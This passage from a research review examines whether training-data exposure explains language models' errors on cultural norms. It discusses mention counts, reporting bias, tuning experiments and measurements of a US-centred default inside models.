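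Suppose a document about biryani mentions India six times and other countries three times. Then d is 1, and the document counts as linking biryani to India. With three mentions of India and four of other countries, d is about −0.4, so the document counts only if "biryani" appears within two sentences of "India". With two and five, d is about −1.3, and the document doesn't count.

The researchers then took each culture for which the model had produced the item and calculated what share of all documents mentioning the item link it to that culture. If a culture's share was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average, they counted the item as memorised for that culture. If the model had produced the item for five cultures or fewer, they instead counted it as memorised for the culture with the highest share, provided that share passed a minimum.

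This gave four types of association:

| Type | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | Training text links the item to this culture far more than to others | Kimono for Japan |
| Generalised from another culture | The model produces one culture's memorised item for a different culture | Kimono for South Korea |
| Merely frequent | The model produces the item for at least half of the cultures, without a strong link to any | T-shirt |
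| Weakly associated | The item resembles the description of a memorised one, or includes a merely frequent one | Robe, black T-shirt |

Merely frequent items made up 79 per cent of the responses about food and 91 per cent of those about clothing, while memorised items made up only 4 per cent and 0.8 per cent. The differences between cultures were large, with about 42 per cent of the food responses memorised for Mexico and none for Trinidad and Tobago.

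The counts predicted much of this pattern:

| Relationship | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents mentioning a culture, and its number of memorised items | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Documents on the topic mentioning a culture, and how often the model gives its items to other cultures | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Documents on the topic mentioning a culture, and the share of its responses with other cultures' items | −0.52 | −0.10 |
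| Frequency of a generic item, and the number of cultures for which the model produces it | 0.52 | 0.55 |

These correlations fit the exposure explanation. The model had more specific associations for cultures that appeared more often in its training text, and it tended to use those cultures' items for other cultures. But the method probably produces part of the first correlation. The researchers used the training text to decide which items were memorised, and a culture that appears in few documents has few that could link it to any item.

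The rule for memorised items also works badly when cultures share something. Suppose the model produces a dish for 20 cultures, and the training text links it equally to three of them and to none of the others. Each of the three is then about 2.4 standard deviations above the average, short of the required 2.6, so the dish doesn't count as memorised for any of them. An item that the model produces for only six or seven cultures can't reach 2.6 even if the text links it to just one. The hijab counts as memorised for Iran but as generalised for Saudi Arabia, although women wear it in both countries. This would be a serious problem for a study of norms, because neighbouring countries often have similar norms.

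The United States is an exception to the general pattern, as it is one of the cultures mentioned most in the training text, yet only about 3 per cent of its clothing responses were memorised and about 96 per cent were generic. The rule may explain this too, because jeans and T-shirts are typical American clothes, but the model gives them to people from most cultures, so they can't count as specifically American. If a model applied American norms to every country, a similar method would classify those norms as generic and miss the bias. However, Li and colleagues didn't test whether the generic clothes came from American text, and people do wear jeans almost everywhere.

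### Exposure and popularity

Famous people and places appear in more text, so it is hard to tell whether a model responds to their fame or to how often their names appeared in its training text. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They counted how often names of people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two newer OLMo models. From a random sample of each type, they chose the 200 least-mentioned and 200 most-mentioned names, for a total of 2,000.

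The models scored each name's popularity from 0 to 1,000 and also chose the more popular of two names. The researchers used views of each name's Wikipedia page as a separate measure of popularity. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with exposure.

| Measure | All names | Rare names | Frequent names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| Smaller model, scores | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
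| Smaller model, pairs | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| Larger model, scores | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| Larger model, pairs | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

The table shows that, within both groups of names, the models' choices between pairs matched exposure more closely than Wikipedia page views matched exposure. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow exposure more closely than Wikipedia popularity. The published figures can't establish this, because they don't include the correlation between the judgements and the page views. For example, the larger model's choices could correlate at 0.80 with exposure and at 0.85 with page views.

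The correlations for all names are also weaker evidence than they look, because the sample leaves out names of intermediate frequency. A measure that perfectly separated rare names from frequent ones, but ordered the names randomly within each group, would have a correlation of 0.75. The correlations within the groups are more informative, and they are weak to moderate.

Even a strong correlation here would be weak evidence about a model's knowledge of social norms. A model may learn that a country is well known from frequent mentions of its name without learning the country's norms, such as who pays for a birthday dinner.

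### When more mentions don't bring better answers

*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) found that models sometimes do worse on items that appear very often in training text. Its dataset contains 58,086 names, foods, places and other items from Arab and Western cultures, in both Arabic and English. In one test, a model must pick out the item in a short text, such as the name of a dish. In Arabic, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 picked out 81 per cent of Arab places and 96 per cent of Western ones. In English, it scored 99 per cent or more for both.

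The researchers estimated how often the models had seen each item by counting it in mC4, a public collection of web text, since the models' own training text isn't public. In Arabic, models generally did best on Arab items that appeared between about 1,000 and 100,000 times. They often did worse on items that appeared fewer than 10 times, as the exposure account predicts, but also on items that appeared more than a million times.

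Many of the most frequent items are also ordinary Arabic words. The name of the dish makloube, for example, also means "flipped". The researchers tested whether these double meanings affect model performance, using the most common Arab place names. The largest models barely reached 70 per cent on names with another meaning, while most models scored near 90 per cent on the rest. Western names written in Arabic rarely have a second meaning. Some Arab names also match words in other languages that use the Arabic script. For example, the name of one Moroccan town is the Persian word for "weight".

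How models split text into tokens may make the problem worse. Common words tend to become single tokens, so a dish whose name also means "flipped" can get the same token as the adjective. Models did worst on place names that formed a single token, especially those with more than one meaning.

The drop in recognition suggests that word counts can be a poor measure of exposure, not that reading more about a dish makes a model worse at recognising it. A count of "makloube" includes every sentence in which the word means "flipped", so it overstates how much the model has read about the dish. The drop also shows that a model can favour Western items in Arabic partly because of the language, not only because of how much text there is about each culture. The test measures whether a model recognises a name in a sentence, which is much simpler than knowing a norm.

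*Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on questions about nine countries in seven languages. The questions covered the dates of wars, the birth years of leaders, and the locations of monuments and national parks. Models did better in Western languages, but they often scored higher on questions about China, India and Japan than on questions about Germany or Spain. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy, averaged over the seven languages.

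| Country | Monuments | Leaders | Wars | National parks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 85% | 63% | 94% | 86% |
| India | 96% | 56% | 71% | 87% |
| Japan | 92% | 46% | 82% | 88% |
| Germany | 80% | 59% | 78% | 67% |
| Spain | 93% | 55% | 59% | 83% |

The ranking of countries changes with the topic. For instance, GPT-4 was more accurate on the birth years of German leaders than on those of Indian or Japanese leaders. Its results for Germany were low partly because it did poorly on questions about Germany asked in Russian. Some countries' questions may also be harder than others', because every country has its own wars and monuments.

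The study by Tanwar and colleagues is evidence against a simple Western advantage, but it doesn't contradict the exposure account. It didn't count how often each country appears in training text, and models may well have been trained on more text about China than about Germany or Spain. OLMo-2's training text mentions China twice as often as France.

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that counting a country's mentions is too crude a measure. It tested eight models on the same 100 questions about official population and health statistics in Nigeria, the UK and the US. In English, the models averaged 50 per cent for the US, 49 per cent for the UK and 20 per cent for Nigeria. The US and UK scores were almost equal, even though the US has a far larger presence online.

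The researchers then tested one leading model on all 54 African countries. It scored 98 per cent on politics, 96 per cent on culture and 26 per cent on statistics. How often the training text mentions these countries can't explain the difference, since that count is the same for all three subjects. Part of the gap may arise because exact figures are harder to get right than cultural facts. But the amount of text containing each fact probably matters too. One survey report supplied 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers, so a model that had learned little from that report would fail most of the questions, however much other text about Nigeria it was trained on.

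A model could be trained on a lot of text about a country's politics and economy and still learn little about how people there expect a guest to behave.

### What writers leave out

Norms are harder to count than foods because of reporting bias. Writers leave many commonsense facts unstated and discuss unusual events at length (*Event knowledge in large language models*, 2022), which is also why the phrase "a white cartoonist" is unusual. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, credit the idea of reporting bias to a 2013 paper by Gordon and Van Durme.

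Researchers have mostly studied reporting bias with physical facts such as colour. A writer has little reason to mention that a banana is yellow but might mention a green one, so a model that only learned which words appear together could get the usual colour wrong. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) concluded that reporting bias limits what models can learn about colour from text alone. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) found that models' answers matched the patterns in Wikipedia better than those in a dataset that the researchers assumed to be free of the bias. But the 2022 study by Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues found that very large models can overcome some forms of it, so a model can sometimes learn facts that its training text rarely states.

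Norms are especially likely to go unstated. In a country where guests always take off their shoes, a novelist doesn't need to explain the custom. Statements such as "Indians remove their shoes at the door" are more likely to appear in guides for foreigners. A count of such statements could therefore be higher for countries whose customs seem unusual to English-speaking writers than for the US, even if the training text contains far more stories in which people follow American norms.

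Counting country names would miss many of those stories too, because Americans writing about home rarely name the country. Such text may help explain the American default, but nobody seems to have tested this by counting it.

A high count can also reflect people breaking a norm. If many texts about a country mention guests wearing shoes indoors, this could be because guests usually do so or because hosts complain when they do. A useful count would have to record the country, the setting and whether the writer approves of the behaviour.

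A literature search found no study that counts statements of norms by country, but existing projects could provide a starting point. In *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026) mention earlier work that extracted cultural knowledge from C4, a large collection of web text, though they warn that C4 contains a lot of noise. A count of norms could also test Eriksson and colleagues' suggestion that models do better on vulgar behaviours because people write about such behaviours more openly.

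### Other explanations for the correlations

Even with a good count of norms, a correlation between exposure and accuracy could have other causes. Rich countries publish more text, but they also tend to have better surveys and reference works, which make it easier to write accurate test questions about them. Countries with large populations also produce more text, although among countries that share a language, population explained less than half of the variation in which countries' answers models favoured.

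Language is another possible cause, because a model's training text may cover a country well but in a language the model handles badly. Karmim and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing countries that share a language, using questions about Latin America and Spain written from Wikipedia articles. In Spanish, all nine models with published results scored 2 to 10 percentage points higher on Spain than on Latin America. Poor Spanish can't easily explain that gap, but the researchers didn't count training text, and the questions about Spain may have been easier. The questions also covered cultural facts, such as the origins of dishes and musical styles, rather than norms.

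A model's accuracy for a country also depends on how typical that country's norms are. A model that gave every country the world's average norms would be fairly accurate for countries close to that average, even if its training text never mentioned them. In the 90-society study, adjusting for typicality and for the range of each society's ratings removed most of the link between development and accuracy. If typical countries also appear more often in training text, exposure will seem to improve accuracy when the improvement is actually due to typicality.

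These factors are hard to separate statistically because they tend to go together and there are only about 200 countries. Comparing norms within one country would help. Suppose the training text contains a lot about kissing in public in Turkey but little about talking on buses there. If exposure matters, a model should estimate Turkish views on kissing more accurately than those on talking. Turkey's wealth, language and population would be the same in both cases, though the researchers would still have to account for some behaviours being easier to predict in every country.

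Researchers can also change the counts. Chan and colleagues trained small models on text selected to mention each country about equally often. The early tendency to choose the country mentioned more often became much weaker, so the uneven counts were probably a cause of it. But evening out the counts meant selecting different documents, which may also have changed the topics in the training text.

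## Experiments that change the training, and measurements inside models

Counts of training text can't show on their own that exposure causes a model's errors, because countries with a lot of text also tend to be rich and well documented. A stronger test is to train identical models on different text while keeping everything else the same, including the amount of text. Apart from chance, any difference between the models must then come from the text.

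To test the exposure explanation for norms, researchers could pretrain two models from scratch and give one of them more text about Kenya. If exposure matters, that model should do better on Kenyan norms but not on Peruvian ones. If it does better on both, the extra text may have taught it something more general, such as how to answer this kind of question.

### Pretraining on news from one continent

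A literature search found no study that pretrained models on controlled mixes of text from different countries and then tested the models on social norms. The closest study tested local facts. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) pretrained some models on English-language news from one continent and others on a mix from four, using 41.9 billion tokens for each model. The single-continent models predicted news from their own continent better than news from elsewhere. The origin of the text therefore changes what a model learns, but predicting a news article is very different from knowing social norms, such as how a guest should behave.

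In another experiment, the researchers trained models on the same articles and varied only whether each article began with a label giving its web address, country and continent. They then asked the models questions such as which agency publishes census figures, once for each of two countries, and checked whether each model shifted towards the right answer both times. All the models compared were told the country during the test. Among models with 3 billion parameters, labels during training raised the success rate from 21.4 to 24.1 per cent.

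This gain can't come from more text about any country, because the articles were identical. The labels helped the models learn which facts belong to which country, so the form of exposure matters as well as the amount. But the gain was small compared with the effect of model size. Without labels in training, models with 1 billion parameters succeeded only 6 per cent of the time.

### Training on native speakers' judgements

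In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) changed post-training instead. They collected 3,490 questions, mostly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, and had native speakers rate models' answers from 1 to 10. They then used preference tuning, which trained models to favour the highest-rated answer to each question over the lowest-rated one.

The test used 150 other questions for each culture, in that culture's language, including 30 about social norms. GPT-4o scored the answers out of 10 by comparing them with reference answers. The table shows the scores on the norm questions before and after tuning.

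| Model | Chinese norms | Arab norms | Japanese norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.55 → 7.90 | 6.33 → 6.93 | 5.67 → 5.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.62 → 5.36 | 2.87 → 3.70 | 2.47 → 2.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.48 → 7.66 | 5.44 → 5.55 | 4.13 → 4.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.93 → 4.53 | 2.03 → 2.46 | 2.40 → 2.43 |

All 12 scores rose, by an average of just under 0.4 points. Each score is based on only 30 questions, so a small rise in any one of them could be chance, but a rise in all 12 is less likely to be. Guo and colleagues conclude that preference tuning helps models that already know a culture more than models that don't. The scores for norms don't fit this conclusion well, since Llama started with low scores and gained the most.

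Some of the improvement had little to do with culture. The researchers also tuned models on general preferences about things like honesty and helpfulness, translated from English. In Arabic, this raised Llama's average across all question types from 3.30 to 3.88, while tuning on the native speakers' judgements raised it to 3.87. The general set was about three times as large as the native speakers' set, which may have helped. In Chinese, tuning on the native speakers' judgements led to a higher score than tuning on the general set, 4.89 against 4.16.

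Another comparison kept the number of training pairs equal and varied the culture they were about. On both the Chinese and Arab culture tests, Llama scored highest when half the pairs were about the tested culture and half were about foreign ones. This mix raised its average from 4.69 with foreign pairs alone to 4.87 for Chinese culture, and from 2.98 to 3.50 for Arab culture. Llama had scored 3.78 on the Chinese questions before tuning, so most of its improvement there apparently didn't require examples about China.

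More pretraining had a much larger effect. Guo and colleagues tested the Swallow models, which other developers had made by continuing to pretrain existing models on Japanese text and then tuning them to follow instructions in Japanese. These are the scores for Japanese norms:

| Model | Original | Preference tuning only | Swallow version | Swallow version with preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
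| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.47 | 2.80 | 5.47 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.67 | 5.80 | 6.90 | 7.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.40 | 2.43 | 4.07 | 4.50 |

This is some of the most direct evidence that more text from a country improves a model's grasp of that country's norms. However, the extra text also improved the models' Japanese, and the questions were in Japanese. Asking the same questions in English would help separate better knowledge of the norms from better Japanese. The Swallow version of a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, scored no better on norms than the original (6.43 against 6.50).

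Guo and colleagues also found signs that people rarely write norms down. Native speakers knew the answers to between 87 and 100 per cent of the norm questions without looking them up. But when the researchers searched Google for each question, the best of the top ten pages scored less than 3 out of 10 on average. For questions about Chinese cultural items, the average was 5.63. Gemma 2 27B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 8.13 on Chinese norms and 5.64 on cultural items. The model may have picked up the norms from text that never states them, or general politeness may have been enough to answer many of the questions.

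### Training on pictures of norms

*NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tested models that can interpret images, using 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries. The two images in a pair differ in one relevant detail. In a Japanese example, a guest gives a plate decorated with four fish in one image and three in the other. Four is offensive because the Japanese word for it sounds like the word for death. The model must say whether each image follows a local norm, breaks one or is neutral, and a pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. Guessing would get about 11 per cent of pairs right, and the best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, got 25.3 per cent.

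The researchers then fine-tuned two Qwen models on about 64,000 generated images with written explanations. They took the norms from a collection based on web text and removed any that appeared in the test. The table shows the percentage of pairs the models got right, followed by F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) for each type of image.

| Result | 4B model, before | 4B model, after | 8B model, before | 8B model, after |
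|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both images right | 14.9 | 27.7 | 19.6 | 26.7 |
| Follows a norm (F1) | 59.7 | 60.5 | 61.1 | 62.5 |
| Breaks a norm (F1) | 12.1 | 29.8 | 19.3 | 35.0 |
| Neutral (F1) | 41.3 | 62.6 | 50.5 | 57.1 |

Because the test norms were not in the training set, the models can't have improved by memorising them. They may have learned related norms or learned to use the three labels better. The second possibility fits the scores, which hardly changed for images that follow a norm. A useful control would be to train another copy on the same kind of task with content unrelated to countries.

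The scores are also low partly because the images are hard to interpret. When the researchers replaced each image with a written description, the 8B model got 40.2 per cent of the pairs right with no extra training, far more than it did after fine-tuning. However, the descriptions also make the task easier by mentioning the detail that matters.

The 4B model gained most in South Asia, South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, where scores rose by 15 to 25 percentage points, compared with 8 to 11 points in Europe. The score for Argentina fell by 11.5 points. The regional pattern fits the exposure explanation, but models also had more room to improve on countries where they started with low scores. Varying the number of training images for each country would be a better test.

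### More languages without better cultural understanding

Exposure to more languages in training does not guarantee that a model will understand more cultures. *CultureScope* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared models on questions about Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures, covering customs and values but also subjects such as geography. PolyLM, which had extra multilingual training, did much worse than Qwen 2.5 models of similar size. On Chinese culture in Chinese, the 13-billion-parameter PolyLM scored 33 per cent and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen scored 87 per cent. On Spanish-speaking cultures in Spanish, they scored 20 and 75 per cent respectively.

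The comparison between PolyLM and Qwen is not a controlled experiment, because the models come from different families and differ in much more than the number of languages in their training. The smaller PolyLM scored between 6 and 14 per cent even though some of the questions are true-or-false or multiple-choice, so it may have failed to answer in the required form. Qwen's high score in Chinese could even support the exposure explanation if its developers trained it on more Chinese text.

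Comparisons within model families are more informative. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared models' answers with the World Values Survey in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Among Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills matched people's values better in all four languages. The OLMo and OpenAI models showed no consistent link. Better language skills therefore don't guarantee a better match with speakers' values, though the study didn't test everyday norms.

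In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of three models on each of 9 to 13 datasets in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, using the same training settings. They then tested the models on cultural knowledge, values and norms to see whether dataset features, such as varied wording or similar meanings, predict which datasets help.

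No feature helped every model and language. For example, the feature linked mainly to meaning correlated at 0.85 with Llama's score on one Arabic test, but at −0.68 with Mistral's score on a test of Japanese culture. With so few datasets and so many possible comparisons, some strong correlations would occur by chance. The experiment still shows that a fine-tuning result from one model may not apply to another. But because it was about the form of the text, it can't show how much text about a country a model needs.

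### Separating pretraining from post-training

Researchers can compare a base model, which has only been pretrained, with the version its developers later tuned. A bias in the base model must come from pretraining. A bias that appears only in the tuned version is harder to explain, because post-training may have created it or just revealed it. Base models often continue a prompt instead of answering it, so a test may fail to elicit a norm they have learned.

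Borah and colleagues found that post-training made some models more likely to put local norms above personal preferences and others less likely. They suggest that training a model to be respectful leads it to favour local norms, while training it to be helpful leads it to favour what the user wants. A model's general ethics could similarly conflict with local norms if its developers reward equal treatment everywhere and a local norm requires deference to older people.

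*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger or instruction-tuned models often had higher correlations with moral surveys across countries. This doesn't show how much the tuning contributed, since size can also improve a model. The finding is also compatible with the studies in which post-training seemed to strengthen a preference for American answers. A tuned model may describe other countries more accurately when asked about them but still assume the US when the prompt names no country.

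### Which information changes a model's answer

CultureLens, the test introduced in *The Culture Within*, compares what a model assumes by default with what it does when given more information. Its scenarios cover 75 countries and come from the Cultural Atlas, a website also used for two of the earlier tests. In one scenario, a guest hands the host a wrapped present at a birthday party. The documented norm for Indonesia is to set the present aside and open it later, and the false norm is to open it immediately.

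The researchers gave three models eight versions of the prompt, some of which included a general value, such as the importance of not offending others. The models either chose between two actions or gave advice in their own words. Two other models compared this advice with the documented norm. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the norm.

| Information in the prompt | Llama, choice | Gemma, choice | Qwen, choice | Llama, advice | Gemma, advice | Qwen, advice |
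|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 | 77.8 | 75.9 | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 75.6 | 83.7 | 87.3 | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| Value | 81.6 | 94.1 | 93.4 | 64.3 | 60.8 | 75.1 |
| True norm | 85.6 | 97.8 | 95.3 | 76.0 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| Country and value | 85.4 | 93.5 | 95.5 | 75.9 | 77.8 | 88.8 |
| Country and true norm | 93.4 | 98.1 | 98.3 | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country, value and true norm | 94.7 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 93.2 | 91.8 | 98.1 |
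| Country and false norm | 36.0 | 29.1 | 44.0 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

The rows with a value use only the 3,495 scenarios that have one, so they aren't exactly comparable with the others. With no information, the models chose the right action 70 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Many of the norms must therefore be common to several countries or easy to guess.

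When the prompt named no country, the models' advice matched the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other 70 countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to 7 to 9 points. When the models chose between two actions with no country named, the gap was much smaller, and for Gemma it disappeared. A multiple-choice test could therefore miss a default toward the five countries' norms that affects the advice people receive.

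When no country was named, the models gave some answers that were wrong for other countries, and the researchers read 45 of these. Nearly all recommended a specific behaviour, typically one suited to a direct, punctual and informal workplace. For example, the models advised using a colleague's first name and called a 15-minute delay unprofessional.

The models were also more likely to accept a true norm when the prompt named the country where it applied. When a prompt described how people beckon someone but named no country, Qwen's answer was that the gesture was incorrect or even rude. When the prompt added that the scene was in Saudi Arabia, the answer changed to appropriate. But naming the country didn't help models reject a false norm, and it made Llama and Gemma more likely to accept one.

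The researchers tested whether the false norm had erased Llama's and Gemma's knowledge of the real one by blocking the false norm's influence inside the models. In scenarios where the models had given the right advice when told only the country, accuracy with the false norm in the prompt was 26 per cent for Llama and 18 per cent for Gemma. Blocking its influence raised accuracy to 89 and 86 per cent. The knowledge was still there, as one would expect, since blocking the false norm is much like deleting it from the prompt. Blocking helped far less in scenarios where the models had lacked knowledge of the real norm.

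The wording of the claim also affected the answers. Attributing the false norm to a guide to local customs cut the share of Qwen's advice that was correct from 48 to 5 per cent. Adding that the user doubted it raised the share to 91 per cent. A wrong answer after a false claim is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks exposure to a country's norms.

### Fine-tuning tested on countries left out of training

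The same study fine-tuned the models on 5,984 examples from 67 countries and tested them on new scenarios from those countries and from eight others. Many training studies lack this comparison between countries included in the training data and countries left out. The table shows how often the models' advice matched the norm when the prompt named only the country.

| Model | Countries in training, before | Countries in training, after | Other countries, before | Other countries, after |
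|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 58.6 | 70.4 | 60.2 | 67.0 |
| Gemma | 63.9 | 73.9 | 62.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen | 73.7 | 78.2 | 73.7 | 77.3 |

The models improved about 60 to 80 per cent as much on countries left out of the training as on those included, so most of the improvement didn't depend on examples from the country being tested. The models may have learned to recommend a definite custom instead of listing options. If so, the training helped them express norms they already knew. They may also have learned norms that neighbouring countries share.

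This training made the models even more likely to accept false norms. When the researchers added examples that correct a false norm, all three models gave the right advice at least 85 per cent of the time despite a false claim, including for the countries left out. But they followed true norms 5 to 7 points less often than before any fine-tuning, and they became less willing to follow a genuine request from a person in the scenario.

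### How far a country's name moves the model

A model represents a prompt as long lists of numbers, called internal states. The researchers recorded the state just before the answer begins, first without a country and then with the scenario's country named. They measured the size of the shift as

σ = ‖h_country − h_none‖ / ‖h_none‖,

where h_none is the state without the country, h_country is the state with it, and the double bars give the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. If a state had only two numbers, (3, 4), its length would be 5. If naming a country changed it to (3, 6), it would move by 2, so σ would be 0.4.

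The researchers averaged σ over each country's scenarios. The US had the smallest shift of all 75 countries in all three models, at 52 to 73 per cent of the average for the 70 countries outside the English-speaking group. Canada and the UK were always among the four smallest, but New Zealand ranked 31st in Gemma. The US shift is probably small because a model's state when no country is named is already close to its state when the US is named.

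Each country has its own scenarios, which complicates comparisons between countries. The American shift was measured on scenarios about American norms, and these may produce smaller shifts whichever country the prompt names. Using the same scenarios for all 75 countries would remove this problem.

Across countries, the shift also correlated with how much naming the country improved the advice, at .56 for Llama, .49 for Gemma and .65 for Qwen. Without the five English-speaking countries, the correlations were still .46, .40 and .59, so those countries don't account for the whole pattern. The result depends on which of the model's layers (successive stages of processing) the researchers measure. In Gemma, the correlation was below zero in some earlier layers and about .70 in many later ones. The researchers had chosen the layers in advance using separate scenarios, so they didn't simply report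 the highest values.

These measurements, together with the advice given when no country was named, are good evidence of a default centred on the US. They don't show that a larger shift causes better advice, because a country whose norms differ greatly from the default could have both a large shift and more room for improvement.

They also don't show whether the default came from pretraining, perhaps from American text that doesn't name the country, or from post-training. The three models give countries similar relative positions, with correlations of .70 to .86, and the researchers think this reflects how the text used to train all three describes those countries. That is plausible, but the developers may also have used similar post-training. Measuring the shift in the same model before and after post-training would show whether the default was already there. Pretraining models on text with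 different mixes of countries would show whether the text had produced it.
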